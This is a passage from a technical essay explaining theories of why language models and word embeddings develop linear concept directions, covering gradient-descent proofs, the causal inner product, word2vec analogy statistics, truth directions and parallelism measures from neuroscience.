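for every such context. The two differences have the same dot product with all of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. Within the subspace that the context vectors span, the differences are parallel, and the proof even makes them equal.

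The argument holds only if the log-odds are the same in every context that does not determine gender, as they would be if the concepts were independent. If gender is directly linked to k other concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that the differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions, which is at most two dimensions for one linked concept and eight for three.

The result does not cover contexts that determine the concept, such as "She is the", although a gender direction should matter most there. It also gives no direction for a concept with even odds, because log 1 is 0, which makes both differences zero within the subspace. The assumption also extends to contexts that rule out both words. If the context establishes that the person is a commoner, "king" and "queen" both have a true probability of zero, so the training text does not determine their ratio. Jiang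 and colleagues consider the assumption stringent, so they turn to gradient descent.

### Contexts that settle the concept

When a context determines a concept's value, the model has to push the probabilities of the wrong tokens towards zero. Softmax probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so the vectors can keep growing throughout training. Jiang and colleagues' main result is about the direction of this growth.

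Their example has three concepts, so g(1,1,1) is the vector of the token that has all of them and g(0,1,1) that of the token that lacks only the first. Let w₁ be the vector of a context that settles only that the first concept is present, and w₀ that of a context that settles only that it is absent. Let v = g(1,1,1) − g(0,1,1). In the first context, the probability of the wrong token divided by that of the right one is exp(−w₁·v). In the second context, the same ratio is exp(w₀·v). Training should make both small, which amounts to minimising

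exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v)

This is a two-class problem within next-token prediction. The difference v acts as a linear classifier that must give w₁ a positive score and w₀ a negative one. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that gradient descent on such a problem makes v ever longer while its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes by the widest margin possible for a vector of a given length.

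Four pairs of tokens differ only in the first concept, one pair for each combination of the other two concepts. The differences between the token vectors in each pair all have the same maximum-margin solution, because the same two contexts apply to each. If the context vectors stay fixed, the four differences converge to the same direction.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, −1), and let two of the differences start at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first already handles w₁ well but gives w₀ a score of 0, so gradient descent mainly increases its second coordinate. The other difference has the opposite problem. If the steps are very small, a coordinate that starts at a has the value log(eᵃ + t) after a training time t, which is the number of steps times their size:

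| Training time t | One difference | Other difference | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 0) | (0, 3.00) | 0 |
| 10 | (3.40, 2.40) | (2.40, 3.40) | 0.94 |
| 100 | (4.79, 4.62) | (4.62, 4.79) | 0.999 |

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Gradient descent never changes the part of a difference that is perpendicular to both contexts, so that part becomes relatively small only as the rest grows, and the rest grows logarithmically. Suppose instead that both differences start out entirely perpendicular to the contexts, each with length 3 and at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity then reaches 0.9 at about t = 580 but doesn't reach 0.99 until about t = 1.5 billion. A theorem about the limit is therefore little help in predicting how parallel the differences will be when training stops.

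In a real model the context vectors change too. Jiang and colleagues first consider one context difference u and one token difference v with the loss exp(−u·v). Each training step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v grows without changing direction, while u − v shrinks, so both vectors turn towards their sum. They then prove a similar result for many token pairs at once, if all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. Random starting vectors in high dimensions roughly meet this condition.

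Under these conditions, the token differences align with one another and with the difference between the two contexts. The same direction can then be used to read the concept and to add it, whereas the three-neuron network needed two directions 35 degrees apart.

Whether a concept's direction stays the same depends on which contexts occur in training. When the contexts in the three-concept example covered only the first two concepts, the second concept's direction was the same whether or not the third was present, but it changed with the first. That is, g(1,1,0) − g(1,0,0) was parallel to g(1,1,1) − g(1,0,1) but not to g(0,1,0) − g(0,0,0). A wider set of contexts separated the first two concepts.

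The same model also predicts that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. If learning that a text is in French does not change the odds of "female", then f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) stays the same. The gender difference, g(queen) − g(king), is therefore perpendicular to the resulting change in f(x). If the representations are matched, it is also perpendicular to the language direction among the tokens.

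### Simulations and Llama 2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, generated from randomly chosen dependencies between concepts. Their model had no layers, only one adjustable vector for each token and each context. With seven concepts, that means 128 tokens and up to 2,187 contexts. The average cosine similarities were:

| Training data | Among token differences | Among context differences | Between tokens and contexts |
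|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts missing | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The third row covers up to 50 random choices of which concepts a context settles. Training with Adam instead gave similarities of at least 0.91 on complete data, and using fewer dimensions than concepts did little harm.

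Real vocabularies lack tokens for some combinations of concepts. For example, sixteen yes-or-no concepts have 65,536 combinations, too many for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to cover. When tokens were missing, the token differences remained fairly parallel, but the context differences did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations introduced new zero probabilities that pulled the vectors in other directions.

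They also looked for matched representations in Llama-2-7B. For each of four language pairs, they averaged the differences between the context vectors of sentences and their translations, then compared this average with the token directions of 27 concepts. As predicted, the directions were more similar for matching concepts than for unrelated ones.

Another test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one saying that a table won't fit through a doorway because it is too "wide" or too "narrow". The average cosine similarity between a context difference and its own token difference was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. Matched pairs were more similar, as predicted, but 0.042 is far below the theory's limit of 1. It corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees, and random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically reach 0.016.

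Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that need more than one dimension, and they still regard the partial alignment as strong support. The partial alignment does support a tendency towards matching, but Llama 2 is very far from the limit in the theorem.

### The causal inner product

Low cosines are also hard to interpret because the training objective does not determine the angles between token vectors. Park and colleagues show this by multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose. This can change the angles between token vectors, but it leaves the dot products f(x)·g(y), the probabilities and the loss the same. If A is a rotation, it turns the concepts' directions relative to the coordinates. So at the last layer, the objective does not depend on whether concepts line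 up with single coordinates.

Park and colleagues base their rule for angles on meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A change from English to French is not separable from a change from English to Russian, because both alter the language. A *causal inner product* is any inner product that makes the token directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

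Such an inner product links measurement with intervention. Let γ be the shared direction of differences such as g(queen) − g(king). A linear probe can measure the concept by using γ as its weights, as the log-odds formula shows. Unlike fitted weights, γ does not pick up correlations in the probe's training data, such as French texts being more often about men.

For intervention, let δ be the direction in which f(x) changes between contexts that differ only in gender, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding δ to a context vector should raise the odds of female words and leave separable concepts alone. It must therefore have a positive dot product with gender's own γ and a dot product of zero with the γ of every separable concept. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, the matrix M of a causal inner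 product turns one vector into the other:

δ = Mγ

In the three-neuron network, for example, the probes for French, question and money have the weights (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). The ordinary dot product of the first two is ¼, so they are not perpendicular. If M has 3 in each diagonal position and −1 everywhere else, multiplying the French probe by M gives (1, 1, −1), which is the vector that French adds. The dot product of this vector with each of the other two probes is 0.

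Working out M directly would require a complete list of the language model's concepts, which nobody has. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the values of separable concepts are statistically independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix can then serve as M. In the example, if the vocabulary has one token for each of the eight combinations, this inverse is 4M, and the factor of 4 doesn't change which vectors are at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which multiplies each vector by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix and then uses ordinary dot products.

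According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues found linear representations in Llama-2-7B for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

### Nonsense concepts at right angles

But finding unrelated concepts at right angles may prove very little. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the whitening method to categories that should not have produced this pattern. Some were random lists, such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine", yet they still came out nearly perpendicular. So did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Even token vectors from an untrained model gave the same pattern.

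Invented groupings of tokens can pass the test partly because of whitening and partly because of the number of dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented grouping would then pass. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in so many dimensions are still nearly perpendicular.

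In later work, Park and colleagues tested for a different right angle, between the vector for "animal" and the vector from "animal" to "mammal". Replacing "animal" with a random vector r makes the test fail, but Lee and colleagues point out that the reason is trivial. If "mammal" and r are nearly perpendicular, then (mammal − r)·r is about −|r|², which is far from zero for any r.

Chance alone would give near-zero inner products between concept directions, which is a serious objection to treating right angles as evidence that concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact*, for example, treats them this way. Only inner products clearly different from zero are informative.

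The objection is much weaker against parallel differences within a concept. Random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so chance cannot explain why many male–female pairs would share a direction. The objection also doesn't affect the proof of δ = Mγ, which concerns what follows if a causal inner product exists. Whether whitening helps in practice is a separate question, and *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that adding it to a method for aligning directions between languages brought no benefit on one measure, across 17 models and four language pairs.

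### Two models with the same predictions

The freedom to apply a matrix A leads to a further question. If two models make identical predictions, how different can their activation vectors be? Let f and g be the vectors of one model and f′ and g′ those of the other, all with d coordinates. Because the log-odds agree,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(z))

for every context x and every pair of tokens y and z. Now take d token pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both models. Write the differences as the rows of a matrix D for one model and D′ for the other. Then D f(x) = D′ f′(x), and therefore

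f′(x) = (D′)⁻¹ D f(x)

The same matrix converts every activation vector, even if the two networks have quite different layers.

The derivation requires the token differences and the context vectors to each span all d dimensions. A classifier with only two outputs fails this condition. If its last layer has 4,096 numbers, its predictions determine only one weighted sum of them, so two classifiers with identical outputs can differ in the other 4,095 dimensions in any way, linear or not.

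Roeder and colleagues (2021), Marconato and colleagues, and Reizinger and colleagues have all worked on results of this kind, which are called identifiability theorems. An invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel, so among models that make the same predictions and meet the variety condition, either all or none have exactly parallel differences for a given concept, though the theorem does not determine which. A probe for one of these models also works on the others once its weights are converted.

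The "all or none" rule covers exactly parallel directions but not angles in general. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 in one model may have a much lower similarity in another, and directions at right angles in one model need not be at right angles in another. Yao and colleagues therefore describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

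The equations also show that, if the context vectors span the space, the king–queen and man–woman steps at the last layer point in the same direction exactly when one pair's log-odds are a fixed positive multiple of the other's in every context. A researcher could therefore use the output probabilities alone to check whether the steps are parallel.

Where the true probabilities are above zero and the model matches them, the predictions already determine whether the differences are parallel, which leaves gradient descent less to explain. Gradient descent has more influence where the true probability is zero, because a softmax model cannot output exactly zero and the vectors can keep growing. In real text, "king" is rare after "She is the", but not impossible. Jiang and colleagues argue that very small probabilities still have the most influence on the directions because they require the largest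 differences between token vectors. That is plausible, but their theorems do not measure the effect in real text.

The identifiability argument is also an idealisation, because it assumes that two models make exactly the same predictions. Separately trained models never do, and the derivation sets no limit on how far their activation vectors can differ when their predictions are merely similar.

### Single tokens and the last layer

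Both theories define concepts through pairs of tokens, which excludes many concepts that interest researchers. Golechha and colleagues mention truthfulness and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter the user), and neither has an obvious pair of words that differ only in that concept. Even "king" and "queen" may differ in more than gender, since they are also different playing cards.

Lee and colleagues stress that both theories' guarantees apply only to the last layer, because the softmax formula connects only that layer's activation vector to the tokens. An earlier layer could store a concept nonlinearly, as in the modular-division network. The proofs therefore do not cover the Othello network's "mine" and "yours" directions, which probes read best in its middle layers.

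## The view that the structure is already in the data

At a model's last layer, the vectors from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel only if the log-odds of "queen" versus "king" rise and fall with those of "woman" versus "man" across contexts. A well-trained model's log-odds match those of its training text. The pattern may therefore be a property of the language, in which case any model that compresses the text well would learn it. The clearest evidence for this comes from models much simpler than a transformer.

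### Word vectors and analogies

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on word vectors could complete analogies. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen".

The best-known method for making such vectors, word2vec, gives each word the same vector in every sentence. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) describes how the program pairs each word in a large text with its neighbours, draws k random pairs for every real pair, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. It is not trained on analogies. During training, each word has a vector w for its role as the central word and another, c, for its role as a neighbour, and the score of a pair is the dot product w·c.

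### From word counts to parallel steps

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 which dot products the best possible word2vec model would have:

w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. It is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" cancels P(c) and k:

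(king − queen)·c = log [P(c|king) / P(c|queen)]

The same holds for "man" and "woman". If the two ratios are equal for every context word c, then king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the two differences are equal.

Some invented figures show what this requires. Each percentage is the chance that a word found near "king", "queen", "man" or "woman" is the context word on the left:

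| Context word | king | queen | man | woman | log (king/queen) | log (man/woman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| beard | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| dress | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| bee | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% | −3.00 | 0 |

"Throne" is far more common near the royal words, but it is equally common near the male and female ones, so it doesn't disturb the analogy. "Bee" disturbs it because there are queen bees but no king bees.

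The formula is close to the one for a language model's last layer, except that the context is a single word instead of a whole text. Both require a model whose dot products represent log probabilities. Matching ratios in the text are therefore not enough to make the vectors parallel. A model with a nonlinear readout, like the one in the modular-division experiment, could reproduce the same ratios from vectors that are not parallel.

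### What each proof assumes

Levy and Goldberg's equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table of PMI values, but in practice they have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. The equation also doesn't explain why the ratios should match.

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) models how text is generated. A topic vector drifts slowly through the space of word vectors, and the probability of the next word is proportional to exp(v·t), where v is the word's vector and t is the current topic vector (as summarised in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, 2019). Under this model, the PMI of two words is roughly the dot product of their vectors, even when the vectors have few dimensions. The most important assumption is that word vectors spread fairly evenly in all directions.

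Real text fits this model poorly in two ways. A PMI table can be split into patterns, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) point out that evenly spread vectors would give every pattern the same strength, whereas the strengths in real text vary widely. Allen and Hospedales object that the model uses the same vector for both of a word's roles, which rules out the negative eigenvalues found in PMI tables from typical texts.

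Allen and Hospedales make no assumption about where the vectors lie. They say that "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if it occurs among the same words as those two do when they appear together. For every context word c,

PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) + error

One part of the error comes from imperfect paraphrasing, and two come from statistical dependence between "man" and "royal". An analogy then consists of two word changes that share the same additions, as when adding "royal" turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". Any three words satisfy the equation if the error may be large, so the equation is informative only when the error is small. The proof applies to full columns of PMI values. Allen and Hospedales assume, but do not prove for word2vec, that shortening these columns to ordinary vectors roughly preserves sums.

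*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives a condition that researchers can check by counting. It requires, among other things, that PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) be the same for every pair in the analogy, such as king–queen and man–woman.

### Attributes that multiply

Korchinski and colleagues offer a reason the ratios might match. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute independently affects which other words the word appears with. In the simplest version, each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words occur together, relative to chance, by 1 + s if the words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ.

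If s is 0.5 for both gender and royalty, "king" occurs with another male royal word 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as often as expected by chance, with a female royal word or a male commoner 0.75 times as often, and with a female commoner 0.25 times as often. Changing the other word from male to female divides the rate by 3 for both royals and commoners. The logarithm of the rate falls by 1.10 in both cases, while the rate itself falls by 1.5 for royals and 0.5 for commoners.

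Writing the attributes of two words as α and β, each +1 or −1, gives

PMI = constant + Σₖ γₖαₖβₖ, with γₖ = ½ log [(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)]

Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are √γₖαₖ and √γₖβₖ. Changing a word's gender changes one coordinate by 2√γ, whatever the other attributes are, so every analogy holds exactly. Twelve attributes give 4,096 possible words, but the table needs at most 13 dimensions.

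Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change how well they fit the word statistics, just as it doesn't change the training objective. The word statistics are therefore no reason to expect the gender vector to line up with a coordinate.

Independent attributes make the ratios match by construction, so the explanation depends on how closely real text resembles the model. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia and tested them on 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as plurals and nationalities. As the model predicts, vectors built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence rates did better than those built from the rates themselves. In simulations, analogies still held despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the possible words. The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy.

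It also explains why analogies still worked when Chiang and colleagues (2020) removed every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". In the model, the gender of "king" also affects how often the word occurs with thousands of others, so the few missing entries hardly matter. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the corresponding entries in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

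### Where analogies fail

Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another method for making word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in BATS, a larger benchmark. The relation between king and queen is evidently not typical of word relations.

A supporter of the data view can reply that the ratios don't match for the relations that lack parallel steps. This reply is fair only if someone measures the ratios separately from the vectors. Relations with matching ratios but no parallel steps would count against the view, or at least against the claim that any good compression preserves the structure.

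Successes can be misleading too, because researchers often exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "man" and "woman" are only 0.3 apart, "king" and "queen" are 1 apart, and the step from "man" to "woman" is at right angles to the step from "king" to "queen". King − man + woman is then 0.3 from "king" and about 1.04 from "queen". The nearest word is "king", but with "king" excluded the answer may well be "queen", even though the steps aren't parallel. The scoring rule that Korchinski and colleagues define avoids this problem by searching the whole vocabulary.

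### Months, years and maps

Many concepts are matters of degree. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to these concepts. They found that how often two months occur together on Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, the figure for January and February is about the same as for July and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along by the same amount barely changes this frequency.

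In a table with this symmetry, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for a month is, up to an overall scale,

[a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …]

The slowest waves are the largest because co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance. The first two coordinates put the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

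On a circle, the direction of "one month later" changes with the month. The step from January to February is at right angles to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August. The same kind of word statistics produces both parallel steps for gender and a closed curve for months. This is an advantage over theories that predict only straight lines.

A linear probe can still read a position from such waves by adding them up to approximate a straight line. For a position on a cycle, the slowest sine wave explains 61% of the variation, the three slowest explain 83% and the ten slowest explain 94%. Years are easier to read because they don't form a cycle. If co-occurrence falls slowly as years get further apart, the largest component is half a wave that rises steadily from the first year to the last, and it explains almost 99% of the variation by itself. This may be why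 probes can read release dates and latitudes from Llama 2. Such probes can work even if moving one year later doesn't add the same vector in every century.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with vectors for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and with the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which they gave prompts such as "In the year 1776". In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve. Some departures from the theory have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. Gemma's vectors for 1735 and 1835 are more similar than the theory predicts because the model processes years digit by digit.

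Karkada and colleagues also set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. Vectors of 1,000 numbers still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", link December to January even if the two months never appear together. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

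This experiment changes the statistics directly, so it is stronger evidence than a similarity in shape. But it used word vectors, and running the same test on Gemma would require retraining the model on altered text.

### Why true statements might share a direction

Word counts do not easily explain a direction for truth, because a false sentence can use the same kinds of words as a true one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to another.

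They checked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, twice the 0.044% that chance would give. If one event in an article is false, the probability that another is false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. These figures are only indirect evidence about false claims, because the labels record whether an event happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as false.

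The toy model learns from sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces uncertainty about the last word by H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. The reduction is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

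Ravfogel and colleagues then trace how a one-layer transformer could detect the falsehood. Attention adds up a contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. In a simplified version with equal strengths, "capital of France" contributes the expected answer, Paris, minus the subject France. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to, minus itself:

- **France, Paris:** (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
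- **France, Rome:** (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which has length 2 if the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1

So each false statement makes the activation vector longer, but in a different direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at this stage. Normalisation makes this possible by dividing the vector by its length. Suppose that the rest of the vector is the same in both cases, with length 1 and at right angles to these contributions. After the division, that part has length 1 for the true statement and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the false one, so a probe that reads it can separate them with a single cut-off. The same division makes the model more confident about its next answer after a true statement.

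When training could adjust all the weights and 99% of the sequences were true, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could read truth from it only after about 7,500. With 99.9% true sequences, the truth direction appeared later, and with no false sequences it never appeared. This supports the view that the structure is already in the data. But a simpler version with fixed, uniform attention developed the direction even without false sequences, so the architecture can sometimes produce it alone. A sharper test would compare clustered errors with the same number of scattered ones.

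Transformers trained on short factual sentences went through the same two stages. In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less likely when the question followed two false sentences rather than two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" vectors at the eleventh layer generally made the correct answer more likely again. Llama thus behaves as if errors cluster, but this doesn't show that clustering created its truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues consider it unlikely that large models use exactly the toy mechanism.

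### From fixed word vectors to whole contexts

A word2vec vector is the same in every sentence, whereas a language model computes a new activation vector each time. For example, the word vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because the word also expresses possibility. When Gemma is given "May" alone, its activation vector has the same distortion at every layer. When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over successive layers. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory does not yet explain this. The theory may describe the structure a language model starts with, which later layers then adapt to the context.

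Context can even reverse a direction's meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then put a conversation about the model's consciousness before the questions. The probe still worked for general science questions, but for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it now rated the answers it had previously classed as false above those it had classed as true. The words in those questions had not changed, so fixed word statistics cannot explain the reversal. The clustering account at least gives context a role, although "true" and "false" never swap sides in the toy model.

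Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a shared direction that represents a fact's place in a list, which has little to do with the meanings of words. The model Qwen2.5-7B read two facts, such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear", followed by a question about one of them. Switching the question from the first fact to the second changed the activation vector in nearly the same direction for new pairs of names, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the direction found earlier. Reversing the order of the facts reversed the direction (−0.93). The names and foods were the same in both orders, so the direction must represent "the second fact" rather than "Bob". In new lists of four facts, adding such a vector made Qwen answer with the intended fact 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model.

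Supporters of the data view could point to regularities in how texts refer back to earlier sentences, but these are much more complicated than counts of word pairs, and nobody has derived the direction from them. The Othello network poses a similar problem, because a table of which moves occur together would not be enough to work out the state of the board.

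## The view that directions form because concepts are reused across contexts

A concept may get a single direction because the network uses it for the same purpose in many contexts. In Othello, the legal moves depend on who owns each disc, and the rule is the same in every position. Whether a text is in French affects nearly every word a language model predicts. If this view is right, a concept whose role changes from one context to the next should have a less consistent direction.

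### Shape in red and in blue

Two concepts, shape and colour, are enough to make this precise. They give four kinds of object: red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. Take the average activation vector of each kind. Subtracting the red circles' average from the red squares' average gives the vector u_red, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives u_blue. The parallelism of shape is the cosine similarity of the two:

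α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

To see what lowers it, let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four averages then have the form

r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + s·c·r_SC

The vector r_S is the part of shape that is the same in both colours. The vector r_SC is the interaction between shape and colour, and it depends on a product, just as the colour of an Othello disc does. Changing a circle into a square adds 2(r_S + r_SC) to a red object but 2(r_S − r_SC) to a blue one. If r_S = (1, 0) and r_SC = (0, ½), the changes are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their parallelism is 0.6. Whenever r_S and r_SC are at right angles,

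α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |r_SC|²/|r_S|²

Without an interaction, α is 1. If the interaction is as strong as shape itself, α is 0.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show how parallelism affects a probe fitted on red objects and tested on blue ones. Suppose that the probe's weights are u_red, that its cut-off lies midway between the two blue averages, and that its readings of blue objects scatter around each average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Its error rate is then about Φ(−α|u_blue|/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the two blue averages are 4σ apart, the formula gives:

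| Parallelism | Errors on blue objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.81 | 5% |
| 0.67 | 9% |
| 0.33 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

The formula resets the cut-off for blue objects, so it tests only whether the direction transfers. If colour also shifts the activation vectors along u_red, a probe that keeps its old cut-off will make more errors.

### Concepts that probes can read but not transfer

Neuroscientists introduced parallelism to study the brain. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Two sets of rules, or contexts, determined the correct response to each image and whether it earned a reward. The context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Once the monkeys had experienced the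 new rule for one image, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that the rules change together.

Four images in two contexts make eight kinds of trial, and there are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four, each a possible concept. Linear probes could read most of the 35 from every brain area, although single neurons had mixed selectivity. But probes for only a few of these concepts also worked on kinds of trial that Bernardi and colleagues had left out when fitting them. The probes for context, reward and response, the three concepts that define the task, transferred best.

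However, probes for context did not always transfer to new kinds of trial. After an image appeared, a probe on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex read the context with about 90% accuracy if its training examples included every kind of trial. When some kinds were left out of training, the probe did no better than chance on them. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on held-out examples even if the concept has no consistent direction.

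Bernardi and colleagues found the same contrast in a small artificial network. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Probes on its second hidden layer could read all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly, but only the probes for the two divisions the network was trained on transferred significantly better than chance.

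Later recordings also show mixed neurons in orderly populations. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes single-neuron responses as seemingly disorganised, even where the population has a clear structure. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, report mixed neurons in people playing a pursuit game.

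### Training on many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked whether learning many tasks is enough to produce consistent directions. Their inputs depended on five hidden variables, like the colour and shape of a berry. One network scrambled these variables into a code of about 200 dimensions. A probe fitted to this code on half of the possible inputs did much worse on the other half. A second network received the code and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task split the five-variable space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary.

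With a single task, the second network discarded almost everything except the answer. With eight tasks, a probe fitted to a new task on half of the possible inputs was right on more than 90% of the other half. With nine tasks, the numerical values of the variables also transferred well, even though the training labels were only yes or no.

Johnston and Fusi argue that the answers to all the tasks depend on the same five variables, so about five directions are enough for any number of tasks, and training strengthens those directions. To test this, they created grid tasks by dividing each variable into two or three ranges and giving each of the resulting 32 or 243 cells a random answer. Knowing the answers to one grid task is almost no help in predicting the answers to another, so these tasks have no directions to share. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not learn to represent the five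 variables in a form that transferred. But networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks still learned directions that transferred well when Johnston and Fusi added more than 45 grid tasks.

The failure on grid tasks is the most informative result, because it shows that more tasks do not always produce directions. The tasks have to use the variables in a consistent way. But a task with a flat boundary compares a weighted sum of the variables with a cut-off, so the successful tasks already had the linear structure that the network developed. These simulations cannot show whether next-token prediction is more like the flat-boundary tasks or the grid tasks.

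They also do not explain why directions are not aligned with neurons, because rotating the activation vectors would not change how well a concept transfers.

### How inputs and targets determine the final parallelism

Yang and colleagues derived how parallelism changes during training. Their basic network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. For each object, it learns to map an input vector to a target vector. The ratio of interaction to shape is νx for the inputs and νy for the targets. If the targets encode only shape and colour, νy is 0. If part of the target depends on the combination of shape and colour, such as an output that is high for red squares and blue circles, νy is above 0.

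After unlimited training, the parallelism in the hidden layer is

α = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

If νx is 0.5 and νy is 0.08, parallelism is 0.33 for the inputs and 0.85 for the targets. The square root of 0.5 × 0.08 is 0.2, so the hidden layer's parallelism ends at 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67.

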